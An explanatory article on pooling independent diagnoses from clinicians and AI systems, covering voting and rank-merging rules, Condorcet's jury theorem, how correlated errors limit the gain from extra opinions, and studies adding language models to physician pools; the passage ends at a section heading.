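# Adding AI diagnosticians to groups of clinicians when their errors overlap

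## How clinicians' separate diagnoses are pooled

One clinician usually makes a diagnosis alone. *Comparison of Diagnostic Recommendations from Individual Physicians versus the Collective Intelligence* (Khoong, Nouri and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates that 5% of American adults who seek outpatient care in a given year experience a diagnostic error, and that such errors may contribute to about a tenth of patient deaths. One remedy is to have several clinicians diagnose the same case without conferring and to combine their answers by a fixed rule. Such a group is called a pool, or collective, and its combined answer is usually more accurate than its average member's. An AI system can also be a member, and its contribution depends on whether it errs on the same cases as the clinicians. However, the rules for combining answers, and the first measurements of how much pooling helps, come from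 pools of clinicians alone.

Pooling judgments is an idea much older than its use in medicine. Radcliffe, Lyson and colleagues (2019), in *Collective intelligence in medical decision-making*, retell Francis Galton's experiment, in which people of varying expertise judged a cow's weight by eye. Most individual guesses were off, but the average came within 1% of the true weight because guesses that were too high offset those that were too low. Diagnoses such as pneumonia and heart attack can't be averaged, so pooling them requires other rules.

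### Cases, answers and scores

Researchers mostly test pooled diagnoses on case vignettes, which are written descriptions of real or invented patients, with the history, examination findings and test results. Vignettes let many clinicians diagnose the same case. Each clinician may answer with one condition or with a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain the case. Researchers score the answer against a reference standard, the answer they treat as true, such as a biopsy result or an expert panel's verdict. Top-k accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k on the list. If a patient has a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) and the clinician lists it second, the answer counts as incorrect for top-1 accuracy and correct for top-3.

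Yes-or-no tasks, such as reading a mammogram for cancer, need two measures of accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the reader flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the reader clears. Neither is much use alone, since a reader who flags everyone has perfect sensitivity but zero specificity.

A large language model is the kind of AI that can diagnose a case from a written vignette. It has learned from vast amounts of text to produce text of its own, including a differential diagnosis. Researchers have since pooled such models' diagnoses with people's, and Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a German science news service, reports that diagnoses noticeably improved.

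### Pools, discussions and assisted diagnosis

Hospitals already have groups that diagnose together. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) mentions team rounds, case conferences and tumor boards, where specialists discuss cancer cases. In these meetings, participants hear one another before settling on a view. *Unity Is Intelligence* (Ronzio, Campagner and colleagues, 2021) lists groupthink, the bandwagon effect and deference to authority as hazards of such discussion. If a senior physician speaks first and four juniors agree, the five votes may reflect only one person's judgement. In a pool, by contrast, nobody sees another member's answer until all the answers are in.

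In some arrangements, clinicians answer separately at first and then revise after seeing their peers' answers. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors*, asked 2,941 clinicians to estimate a patient's risk from a vignette and then gave them two chances to revise. Some saw the average estimate of four anonymous peers before revising, and the others revised on their own. Accuracy, which the researchers measured by closeness to the correct risk, rose by 5.0 percentage points among those who saw their peers' estimates and by 2.5 among those who did not. But from the second round on, the answers of clinicians who saw their peers' estimates were no longer independent, so forty final estimates from one network carried less information than forty independent ones.

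In assisted diagnosis, a clinician looks at a computer's answer before deciding, so the result is a single judgement that the computer has already influenced. A pool of one clinician and one computer involves the same two parties, but each produces a diagnosis separately before the two are combined.

### Voting on yes-or-no questions

The simplest way to pool answers to a yes-or-no question is a majority vote. Suppose three readers are each right on 80% of images and their errors are unrelated. All three are right on 51.2% of images (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and exactly two are right on another 38.4%, so the majority is right on 89.6%. If each reader were right on only 40% of images, the majority would do worse than a single reader, at 35.2%. Real readers' errors usually overlap, which shrinks the gain from voting.

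In *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues (2018) combined separate readings of X-rays and magnetic resonance images of the lower spine. Sensitivity and specificity both rose as they added readers, so the pool did not become more sensitive simply by flagging more people, which would have lowered its specificity.

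A group can be more accurate than its average member but less accurate than its best one, so a hospital might reasonably ask whether to rely on its best reader alone. Ralf Kurvers and colleagues examined this in 2016 using two existing datasets on breast and skin cancer diagnosis, which held more than 20,000 diagnoses by more than 140 doctors. They calculated each doctor's accuracy, put doctors together in groups, and combined their diagnoses either by majority vote or by adopting the most confident doctor's answer. According to the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, groups outperformed their best member only if the members were similarly accurate, and did worse than that member if accuracy differed too much. This held for groups of different sizes and for better and worse top performers.

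If one reader is right 90% of the time, two others are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote of the three is right in 79.2% of cases. That is above their average of 70% but below the best reader's 90%, because the two weaker readers outvote the strong one when only they are wrong. Three readers who are each right 80% of the time, also with unrelated errors, reach 89.6% by majority vote, which is better than any of them alone.

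The spine study found the same pattern, and its advice to pool when nothing is known about the individual readers' accuracy is sensible, since the pool at least beats the average reader. Following the best reader instead requires a record of cases with known outcomes that is long enough to identify that reader. The same is true when the pool includes an AI, which may be far more or far less accurate than the clinicians.

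### Merging ranked lists

Most diagnosis is open-ended, with thousands of possible conditions, and three clinicians may well give three different first answers. A plurality vote, which picks the most common answer even without a majority, then ends in a tie. It also discards each clinician's second and third choices.

Barnett and colleagues used a rule that keeps this information. Each diagnosis gets 1 divided by its rank, so first place earns one point, second place half a point, and third place a third of a point. Adding up each diagnosis's points across clinicians gives the pool's ranked list. For example, three clinicians might see the same breathless patient. Clinician A lists pneumonia and then pulmonary embolism. Clinician B lists embolism and then pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. Clinician C lists bronchitis and then embolism.

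| Clinician | Pulmonary embolism | Pneumonia | Bronchitis | Pericarditis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Embolism comes first with 2 points, although only B ranked it first. In a plurality vote on first choices, embolism, pneumonia and bronchitis would have tied with one vote each.

The exact weights hardly matter, as long as higher-ranked diagnoses get more points. Barnett and colleagues also tried 1 divided by the square of the rank, which cuts a second place to a quarter of a point, and groups of nine did about equally well under both rules (85.6% and 85.8% top-3 accuracy). When every diagnosis on a list got equal points, the top-1 accuracy of groups of nine was only 62.3%, compared with 70.3% under the 1/rank rule. Clinicians' rankings evidently help identify which of their diagnoses is most likely.

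### Counting free-text answers

Before clinicians' diagnoses can be pooled, someone has to decide which answers mean the same thing. If one doctor types "OSA" and another types "obstructive sleep apnea", a simple program counts two conditions. Khoong and colleagues used a platform whose automatic tally treated "blood pressure measurement" and "BP measurement" as separate recommendations, and two of the investigators had to remove the duplicates by hand.

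In *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics*, Kurvers, Nuzzolese and colleagues (2023) automated the matching with SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary that covers more than 78,000 diseases. Every concept has a numerical identifier and a list of synonyms. Their program first removes filler words, changes British spellings to American ones and plurals to singulars, and identifies acronyms. Then it looks for a concept with a name that exactly matches the resulting text. "OSA" and "obstructive sleep apnea" both lead to identifier 78275009, while plain "sleep apnea", a broader concept, leads to 73430006. About 5% of clinicians' answers fit more than one concept. For instance, "Kaposi's sarcoma" is listed both as a disorder and as a type of abnormal tissue. In such cases the program chooses the disorder.

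Exact matching loses some answers. The program found a concept for 41,242 of 47,772 answers, about 86%, and the researchers discarded the rest, including any correct diagnoses worded too unusually to match. The great advantage is that the program does not need the correct diagnosis, so a clinic could run it on a patient whose illness is still unknown.

Hand-matching in research has a subtler flaw, which Kurvers and colleagues pointed out in Barnett's work. In that work, a physician compared each answer with the correct diagnosis and merged only the synonyms of that diagnosis. Suppose the patient has an embolism and two doctors wrongly answer "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", which are the same thing. Their points go to two separate entries instead of one, which makes it easier for the correct diagnosis to rank above them.

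### Results from the Human Diagnosis Project

The largest tests all come from the Human Diagnosis Project (Human Dx), an online platform where physicians and medical students write teaching cases and solve each other's. Barnett and colleagues took 1,572 cases from 2014 to 2016, each with at least ten answers. Most of the 2,069 people who solved them were residents or fellows (doctors still in training), a fifth were fully qualified attending physicians, and another fifth were students. For each case, the researchers drew ten answers at random, used one to represent a lone diagnostician, and formed groups of two to nine from the others. An answer counted as correct if its top three diagnoses included the one the case's author intended or an alternative the author had listed.

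Individuals were right on 62.5% of cases. Groups of two gained 12.5 percentage points, groups of five gained 17.8, and groups of nine reached 85.6%. More than half of the total gain came from adding the second clinician. Some clinicians offer only one diagnosis, so a group's longer merged list gives it more chances to be right. But groups of nine were still 19.7 points ahead of individuals when Barnett and colleagues allowed only one diagnosis per person and one per group.

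On 166 cases within their own specialty, 54 specialists, each working alone, were right 66.3% of the time. Pairs of doctors from outside the specialty were right on 77.7% of such cases, and groups of nine on 85.5%. But individual non-specialists were right on 63.9%, so the groups had only a small specialist advantage to overcome. Teaching cases that present all the relevant findings in order may not draw on much of what a specialist knows.

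Kurvers and colleagues reanalysed the same cases with their automatic matching, keeping the 1,333 for which SNOMED CT held an exact match to the correct diagnosis, with ten diagnosticians for each. Top-3 accuracy rose from 46% for one person to 76% for ten. Both figures are lower than Barnett's, presumably because the scoring was stricter. When they also accepted slightly broader or narrower concepts as correct, accuracy rose at every group size. This analysis reuses the same cases, so it is not independent confirmation. It does address the divided-opposition problem, because the program also merges synonyms of wrong diagnoses, and pooling still raised accuracy by 30 percentage points.

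### General practice, with and without decision support

In *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024) studied general practitioners, who see patients early and have to decide what to ask. They reused data from two British experiments on chest pain, abdominal pain and breathlessness. In one, 260 practitioners worked through nine vignettes on a screen and had to request the information they wanted. In the other, 30 practitioners interviewed actors who played twelve patients.

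Both experiments were originally designed to test a decision support system, a program that lists conditions to consider based on the patient's age, sex and complaint. Some practitioners worked without it, and others saw its list at the start of the consultation. In the vignette experiment, a third group saw the list only after giving a preliminary diagnosis, which they could then change.

From these answers, Blanchard and colleagues simulated groups of three to nine and compared ways of choosing the group's diagnosis. The plurality vote was more accurate than the average individual in every condition, and its advantage grew with group size. Choosing the most confident member's diagnosis helped a little with the vignettes but not with the actors, where confidence was unrelated to accuracy. Choosing the most experienced member's diagnosis lowered accuracy. More experienced practitioners were,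 if anything, slightly less accurate.

How pooling unassisted diagnoses compared with giving one practitioner the software depended on the experiment. On the vignettes, individuals scored 63% without support and 69% with the early list. Three unassisted practitioners voting together roughly matched one with the early list, and larger groups did better. With the actors, individuals scored 48% without support and 57% with it, and even the largest unassisted groups were slightly less accurate than one practitioner with support. In both experiments, the best results came from a vote among practitioners who had each seen the early list. These practitioners voted separately but had all seen the program's suggestions, so a bad suggestion could in principle mislead several of them at once, though in these experiments the benefit of the list outweighed that risk.

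Voting lowered accuracy on one of the nine vignettes, on five of the twelve actor cases without support and on two of the twelve with it, which the averages don't show. A plurality vote works when the correct diagnosis is more popular than any single wrong one. If 40% of doctors are right and the rest are spread over half a dozen other conditions, a large group will find the answer, but if 50% share one mistake, enlarging the group makes that mistake more likely to win. Ronzio and colleagues found the same problem when they pooled readings of ten electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), mostly by students and young doctors. Groups were much more accurate than individuals on most of the recordings but less accurate on three, and on two of those three only 10% of readers had given the correct answer.

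### Groups that never met

The groups in all these pooling studies were simulated. Clinicians answered alone, often years earlier and for some other purpose, and researchers then combined their answers to calculate what a group would have concluded. Centola and colleagues observe that the vast majority of studies in this field work this way. The method guarantees that the answers are separate and lets researchers test thousands of combinations from one survey. But no clinician in these studies knew that colleagues would share the decision. Knowing this might make people more careless or more willing to name an unlikely condition. The studies also involved no patients waiting for additional opinions, and nobody used the pooled diagnoses to treat anyone.

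Pooling delays the diagnosis, as Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge, and takes more of doctors' time. They suggest that the first practitioner could send a written summary to two colleagues, but they leave open whether that practitioner, an independent one or the patient should combine the replies. The cases studied are also clearer than those in everyday practice. Human Dx removes or revises cases that users find unclear, and every case in the two general practice experiments had exactly one diagnosis that fitted all the evidence.

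Khoong and colleagues tested pooling on 35 real requests that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. They posted the requests on Human Dx and merged the replies of a median of seven physicians per case. Most of these patients had no diagnosis yet, so the physicians suggested what to do next, and the study compared their suggestions with the steps that two specialists both recommended. The merged list contained at least one of those steps near the top in 69% of cases, against 45% for individual physicians. Pooling had no advantage on the strictest test, which required all the specialists' steps to be at the very top (20% against 22%). Merged lists also included something potentially harmful, such as an unnecessary invasive test, more often than individual lists did (54% against 41%). With so few cases, that last difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11), but it is plausible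 that pooling contributes to it, because merging several doctors' suggestions produces a longer list, with more room for both the right step and a harmful one.

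## How correlated errors limit what another opinion adds

A group corrects one member's mistake when the others outvote that member, which they won't do if they have made the same mistake. This loss of error correction is easiest to calculate for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scan shows a tumor, because two readers who are both wrong must have given the same answer.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

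In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a majority is more reliable than one person. His jury theorem covers questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that all voters have the same chance of being right, above one half, and that their errors are unrelated. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty. If each reader is right on 80% of images, a majority vote is right on 89.6% with three readers, 94.2% with five and 98.0% with nine.

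Readers who never speak to each other can still make related errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) traces this to common causes, such as shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and conditions that affect everyone's judgement. Two radiologists in different cities may both miss a tumor because a rib hides it on the image they both received. If one is wrong, the image is more likely to be misleading, so the other is more likely to be wrong too.

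The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a version of the theorem that allows for common causes. Accuracy still rises as voters join, but usually stops short of certainty. The limit on accuracy is the share of cases in which the evidence makes a typical voter more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the share in which it makes the two equally likely. If 85% of images lead typical readers to the correct answer and 15% mislead them, even a very large group will be right on only about 85%.

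### Readers who sometimes share a verdict

Suppose again that three readers are each right on 80% of images. On 30% of images, something about the image leads all three to the same verdict, which is right 80% of the time. On the other 70% they judge independently, each still with 80% accuracy. The majority is now right on 86.7% of images (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.896) instead of 89.6%, so adding two readers to the first gains 6.7 percentage points instead of 9.6.

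In this example, each reader is wrong on 20% of images and the error correlation is 0.3. Any two readers are therefore both wrong on 8.8% of images (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.2). If their errors were unrelated, that figure would be 4%, which is 4.8 points lower. If they always erred together, it would be 20%, which is 16 points higher than with unrelated errors. The correlation is the ratio of these two differences, 4.8 / 16 = 0.3.

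Even an unlimited number of readers would reach only 94% accuracy, because they would be right on every image they judged independently but on only 80% of the rest. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) credits Philip Boland and colleagues with formalising this kind of ceiling in 1989. In Boland's model, an opinion leader gives a verdict and each of the other voters copies it with some probability. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates that model into covariances and correlations, so that results about one can be applied to the other. Copying a leader differs slightly from the whole group sharing a verdict on the same images. If two junior doctors, as accurate as their senior, each copy the senior's verdict on a separate random 30% of cases, their errors correlate with the senior's at 0.3 but with each other's at only 0.09.

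Sharing verdicts also makes agreement weaker evidence. Three independent readers, each 80% accurate, all agree on 52% of images and are right on 98.5% of those. With the shared verdicts, they all agree on 66.4% of images but are right on only 90.1% of those. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a unanimous panel looks the same to its user whether it is right or wrong. A user who assumes the advisers are independent will therefore trust unanimity too much.

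### What a third vote can change

In a majority vote of three, the third vote matters only when the first two readers disagree. This gives an exact formula, with P standing for probability:

accuracy = P(first two both right) + P(they disagree) × P(third right when they disagree)

In the example with shared verdicts, the first two readers are both right on 68.8% of images and disagree on 22.4%. They disagree only on images they judge independently, so the third reader is right on the usual 80% of those. The total is 0.688 + 0.224 × 0.8, which is again 86.7%.

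If an AI replaces the third clinician, the remaining two are still both right, and still disagree, exactly as often as before. The only number that changes is how often the third opinion is right when they disagree. An AI that is right on 60% of the disputed images brings the pool's accuracy to 82.2%, which is worse than with a third clinician, while one that is right on 95% of them brings it to 90.1%. An AI that did no better than a coin toss on disputed images would leave the pool at 80%, the same as one clinician alone. Even a perfect AI could only raise it to 91.2%, because both clinicians are wrong on the other 8.8% of images and outvote it.

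The AI's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what it will add. Two AI systems, A and B, could each be right on about 900 of 1,000 images but wrong on different ones.

| | Clinicians both right | Clinicians disagree | Clinicians both wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of images | 688 | 224 | 88 | 1,000 |
| System A right | 688 | 134 | 78 | 900 |
| System B right | 688 | 213 | 0 | 901 |
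| Majority with A right | 688 | 134 | 0 | 822 |
| Majority with B right | 688 | 213 | 0 | 901 |

System A is right on 78 of the 88 images that both clinicians get wrong, and B is right on none of them. The pool still does far better with B, because under a majority vote the two clinicians outvote A on those 78 images. A's errors correlate with each clinician's at 0.29 and B's at 0.62, so choosing by error correlation would have favored A. Low correlation helps only if the rule for combining answers can make use of it. To benefit from A, a hospital would need a different rule, such as having someone review the image again when A contradicts two clinicians who agree.

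### The effective number of opinions

For numerical estimates, such as a patient's percentage risk of a heart attack, a formula can measure how much information is lost when errors overlap. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that dependent sources provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the most they can provide together tends to be remarkably low.

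The formula follows from the variance of an average. Suppose n clinicians each estimate the risk, and each one's error has variance σ², a measure of how widely it scatters. If the errors are unrelated, the error of the average has variance σ²/n, so it shrinks steadily as clinicians join. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs adds ρσ² to the variance of the total. Dividing by n² gives the average an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Independent clinicians would achieve the same precision if there were only

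n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

of them. This is the effective number of opinions. As n grows, it approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ.

| Error correlation | 2 opinions | 3 opinions | 10 opinions | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Ten estimates with a correlation of 0.6 give less information than two independent ones. This result surprised people in the field enough that Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) wrote *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* to explain it intuitively. An extra expert whose estimates correlate with those already collected usually adds very little information.

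*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) restates the formula and connects it to Robin Hogarth's earlier work on which expert to add next. Hogarth measured an expert's validity, the correlation between the expert's estimates and the truth, and found that the overlap between experts matters as much as their average validity. If two experts each have a validity of 0.6 and their estimates correlate at 0.8, their average has a validity of 0.63. Replacing one of them with a weaker expert, whose validity is 0.5 but whose estimates correlate with the other's at only 0.2, raises the average's validity to 0.71. On this reasoning, a mediocre AI whose errors differ from a clinician's could be a better second opinion than another good clinician.

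For votes, the effective number is only a guide. It measures how much an average scatters, but a majority vote depends on how many people are wrong at once, which pairwise correlations don't determine. Braha and de Aguiar cite a 2010 analysis by Serguei Kaniovski, who calculated the best and worst majority accuracy possible for given individual accuracies and correlations. Three readers with 80% accuracy and an error correlation of 0.3 between every pair have an effective number of 1.9, but their majority can be right on anywhere from 73.6% to 91.2% of images. The top figure, which is better than three independent readers manage, applies when two readers never fail together without the third failing too. The bottom figure, which is worse than one reader alone, applies when two readers often fail together but all three never do.

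Even so, a low effective number is a useful warning. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine language models from seven developers judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference standard was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so by the formula their nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding similar models could never raise that above about 2.6. The models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. If the models had kept their individual error patterns but their errors had overlapped only as much as the difficulty of the items explained, the majority vote would have been right on about 94%.

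All nine models failed on 51 pairs of sentences. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Choosing models from different companies helped little, since their errors correlated almost as strongly as those of models from the same company. The task was not medical, but the result is a reason for caution about adding several AI systems to a group of clinicians and counting each as a full vote.

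### Weighting votes by accuracy

A majority vote counts everyone equally. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that no other rule makes fewer errors when voters are independent and equally accurate and both answers are equally likely beforehand. When voters differ in accuracy, the best rule gives more weight to the more accurate ones.

The right weight for each vote depends on the voter's odds of being right. A clinician who is right 80% of the time is right four times for every error, so the odds are 4 to 1. When two such clinicians agree and their errors are unrelated, their odds multiply to 16 to 1, so they are right 94.1% of the time (16/17). Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so each voter can have a fixed weight equal to the natural logarithm of their odds. The pool adds up the weights on each side and chooses the side with the larger total.

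A clinician who is right 80% of the time has a weight of 1.39, so two who agree have a combined weight of 2.77. An AI that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, which is more than either clinician's but less than their combined weight. In a group of three, its vote therefore decides the outcome only when the clinicians disagree, as it would under a simple majority vote. At 95% accuracy, the AI's weight rises to 2.94, so the group should follow its diagnosis even when both clinicians agree on a different one.

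When an AI votes with two independent clinicians who are each 80% accurate, the majority is less accurate than the AI alone if the AI's accuracy is above 94.1%, which is how often the two clinicians are right when they agree. The majority is right on 94.4% of cases with a 95% AI (0.64 + 0.32 × 0.95), and on only 95.7% with a 99% AI.

When the clinicians' errors overlap, the AI needs less accuracy to outvote them. In the example with shared verdicts, two clinicians agree on the right verdict for 68.8% of all images and on a wrong one for 8.8%, so the odds that they are right when they agree are about 7.8 to 1. An AI whose errors are unrelated to theirs should therefore outvote them once its accuracy exceeds 88.7%. If the AI's errors also overlap with the clinicians', the simple weights no longer apply, because its vote partly repeats evidence already supplied by theirs. Someone would then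 have to work out from past cases how often each verdict was right for each combination of votes.

Weights based on accuracy alone cannot make up for errors that all panel members share. When Kohli weighted the nine language models by their measured accuracy, the panel's score rose from 72.0% to 72.2%.

These calculations also assume that both answers are equally likely before anyone looks at the case, a condition that Grofman, Owen and Feld, in *13 theorems in search of truth*, list among the assumptions behind Condorcet's theorem. In screening, most people don't have the disease. If 1% of the people screened have cancer, and two independent readers with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity both flag an image, the chance of cancer is still only about 14%, because the two flags raise the odds from 1 to 99 to just 16 to 99. The weights for a screening program have to account for how common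 the disease is and treat a flag and an all-clear separately.

### When a human and an AI beat two of a kind

A fixed weight gives all of a diagnostician's answers equal influence, even though people and machines are more confident in some answers than others. A pool of two depends on these differences in confidence because its vote is tied whenever its members disagree. Without further information, it can only defer to the member with the better record.

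In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) built a statistical model that combines two classifications using the confidence in each. They had 145 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven, and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition programs classified the same 4,800 images. The researchers then compared pairs of two people, two programs, or one of each, and tested whether the mixed pair outperformed both of the others. This is a harder test than the usual one for complementarity, which requires only that a combination outperform the better of its two members.

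Mixed pairs often passed, because people and programs found different images difficult. The model estimates a correlation between the underlying scores that two classifiers give to each possible label. It was about 0.4 for a person and a program, about 0.7 for two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two programs. (These are correlations between scores, so they are not directly comparable with the error correlations above.)

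The model also yields a condition for when the mixed pair wins. Let a be the strength of a classifier's signal, meaning how far the score for the correct label tends to stand out from the noise. A pair of the same kind has a combined strength of

a × √(2 / (1 + ρ)),

where ρ is the correlation between its two members. For a human with strength h and a machine with strength m, the combined strength is

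√((h² + m² − 2hmρ) / (1 − ρ²)).

The pair with the greatest combined strength is the most accurate. Higher error correlation between two humans or between two machines weakens those pairs, which makes it easier for a mixed pair to outperform them. Higher error correlation between the human and the machine usually weakens the mixed pair, though it can help if one is much better than the other.

Steyvers and colleagues plotted the condition for a mixed pair to outperform two humans or two machines, using correlations of 0.33 for the mixed pair, 0.62 for two humans and 0.71 for two machines. If human and machine are equally good, with strengths of 1, the combined strengths are 1.23, 1.11 and 1.08, so the mixed pair is the strongest. Putting other values into the formulas shows that it remains the strongest only if the machine's strength is between about 0.79 and 1.39 times the human's. Below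 that range two humans do better, and above it two machines do. If the human and machine scores had no correlation, the range would widen to between about 0.48 and 2.43, so even then a very weak partner would be a worse choice than a second human or a second machine.

The experiments matched this pattern. Across 320 comparisons, mixed pairs did better mainly when the person and program performed at similar levels, and the weakest program, AlexNet, was not always a better partner than a second human. Within that range, a program that was less accurate than people could still add more than another person would, and people could still help a program that outperformed them.

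Confidence made a large difference. On the most distorted images, mixed pairs were right 74.8% of the time when the model used both members' confidence and corrected for each one's habitual mistakes, compared with 63.6% when it did neither. The programs' confidence scores contributed more than the people's, probably because programs scored every label while people rated only the one they chose.

The pattern found with distorted photographs might not hold for diagnosis. People and image-recognition programs process those photographs quite differently, while doctors and language models may have learned from many of the same medical texts. The model that combined the person's and program's judgments was also trained on images with known labels, which showed how reliable each was.

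### When the AI's quality is uncertain

Hospitals often lack such a record. If an AI has been right on 95 of 100 local test cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%, so it is unclear whether it should outvote two clinicians who agree. A new software version or a different mix of patients would make even that estimate doubtful.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, analyse how a decision maker can safely use an AI without knowing how accurate it is. In their model, a person estimates an unknown quantity and can also see an AI's estimate. The person knows how reliable their own estimates are and how the AI's estimates tend to vary with them. This second relationship is easy to measure, since the person and the AI can both assess as many cases as they like. The person does not know how closely the AI's estimates track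 the truth, because finding that out requires cases with known outcomes. Byun and Wilder look for a rule that uses the AI and is guaranteed to do better than ignoring it, however good or bad the AI turns out to be within the limits the person considers plausible.

Almost any AI is useful if its quality is known. Its estimate only has to contain some information about the truth that the person's own estimate lacks, and the best rule for combining the two estimates gives that information the appropriate weight. This holds even if their errors are correlated.

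When the quality of the estimates is uncertain, the correlation between their errors becomes crucial. If the AI's estimate is higher than one would expect from the person's, the true value may be higher than the person thinks. But if the AI tends to share the person's errors, its estimates may follow the person's more closely than they follow the truth, and then the best adjustment is downward. Without enough known outcomes, the person can't tell which way to adjust.

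Byun and Wilder prove that a gain is guaranteed if the AI is known to track the truth at least to some minimum degree and its errors are not positively correlated with the person's. When the errors may be positively correlated, a guaranteed gain is possible only if

γ < δ × v.

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two sets of errors (how strongly they move together), δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth, and v is the share of the variation in the person's estimates that the truth does not explain.

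For example, if δ is 0.8 and a quarter of the variation in a clinician's estimates is noise, γ must be below 0.2. If only a tenth of the variation is noise, γ must be below 0.08. The better the clinician, the lower γ must therefore be for them to use an AI safely when its errors may overlap with their own. The guaranteed gain grows with the square of the gap between the two sides of the inequality, so halving the gap cuts the gain to a quarter. In simulations with an error correlation of 0.8, the cautious rule beat the person alone only when the person's estimates were noisier than the AI's.

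An AI that fails this condition may still help on average, but the person could not be sure of that in advance. Byun and Wilder obtain a similar result for yes-or-no decisions, where the person should overrule their own judgement only if the AI's estimate justifies doing so under every plausible assumption about its quality. When the person's and the AI's errors overlap heavily, that rarely happens, so the person's decision usually stays the same.

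They then checked whether errors overlap in practice, using predictions by people and by OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The error correlation was 0.963 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events and trends, and 0.216 for predictions of the results of 43 social science survey experiments. Both correlations are positive, which makes a gain harder to guarantee. Neither dataset is medical, and the ForecastBench figure probably overstates the overlap in diagnosis. When a surprising event happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong together, however differently they reasoned. A patient's disease, by contrast, is already there to be found, although inconclusive evidence can mislead everyone in a similar way.

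Prompting the model to think differently did not reliably fix the overlap in errors. A prompt to reason as a contrarian lowered the correlation to 0.498 on ForecastBench and to −0.338 on the survey experiments. The latter was the only negative correlation any prompt produced, and the resulting gain in accuracy was small. A prompt to directly predict and correct human errors raised the correlation on ForecastBench to 0.995.

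### Why open-ended diagnosis is more forgiving

When two people both get a yes-or-no question wrong, they give the same wrong answer. In open-ended diagnosis, they can name different wrong conditions, in which case their votes do not add up. Everyone who gets the case right votes for the same diagnosis, while the wrong votes may be split among many conditions.

Three diagnosticians who are each right on only 40% of cases, with unrelated errors, lose accuracy by voting on yes-or-no questions but gain accuracy when each case has ten equally likely wrong diagnoses. With ten wrong diagnoses, at least two of the three name the correct one in 35.2% of cases. In another 43.2%, exactly one does, and nine times out of ten the other two name different wrong conditions. That produces a three-way tie, and a random pick among the three is correct a third of the time. The group is therefore right on 48.2%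 of cases, compared with 40% for each member alone.

Larger groups benefit more from pooling their diagnoses, since the correct diagnosis only needs more votes than any single wrong one. If nine diagnosticians are each right 40% of the time and their errors are spread evenly over about ten wrong diagnoses, the correct diagnosis gets 3.6 votes on average and each wrong one gets about half a vote. Condorcet's jury theorem extends to plurality votes if the voters are independent and equally accurate.

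When two clinicians make different errors, adding an AI can also produce the right diagnosis even though both were wrong, which cannot happen in a majority vote on a yes-or-no question. Suppose a patient has a pulmonary embolism. One clinician lists pneumonia first and embolism second, the other lists bronchitis and then pericarditis, and the AI puts embolism first. Under the rule that gives each diagnosis 1 divided by its rank, embolism wins with 1.5 points, while pneumonia and bronchitis get one each. If both clinicians had put pneumonia first, pneumonia would have won with two points.

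In an open-ended pool, how often two diagnosticians name the same wrong condition matters more than how often both are wrong. Language models may be more prone to sharing wrong answers with each other. Kohli cites a 2025 study by Elliot Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, which agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks. If diagnostic models behave similarly, several of them could outvote a clinician who has the correct diagnosis.

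## What happened when language models joined pools of physicians

If language models tend to share wrong answers, a physician who joins them may contribute something that another model would not. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, using 2,133 text-only cases from Human Dx, the platform behind the largest studies of pooled physicians. They combined 40,762 differential diagnoses by physicians with the answers of five language models. Overall, the mixed pools were more accurate than single physicians, single models, and pools of only physicians or only models.

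### Building the pools

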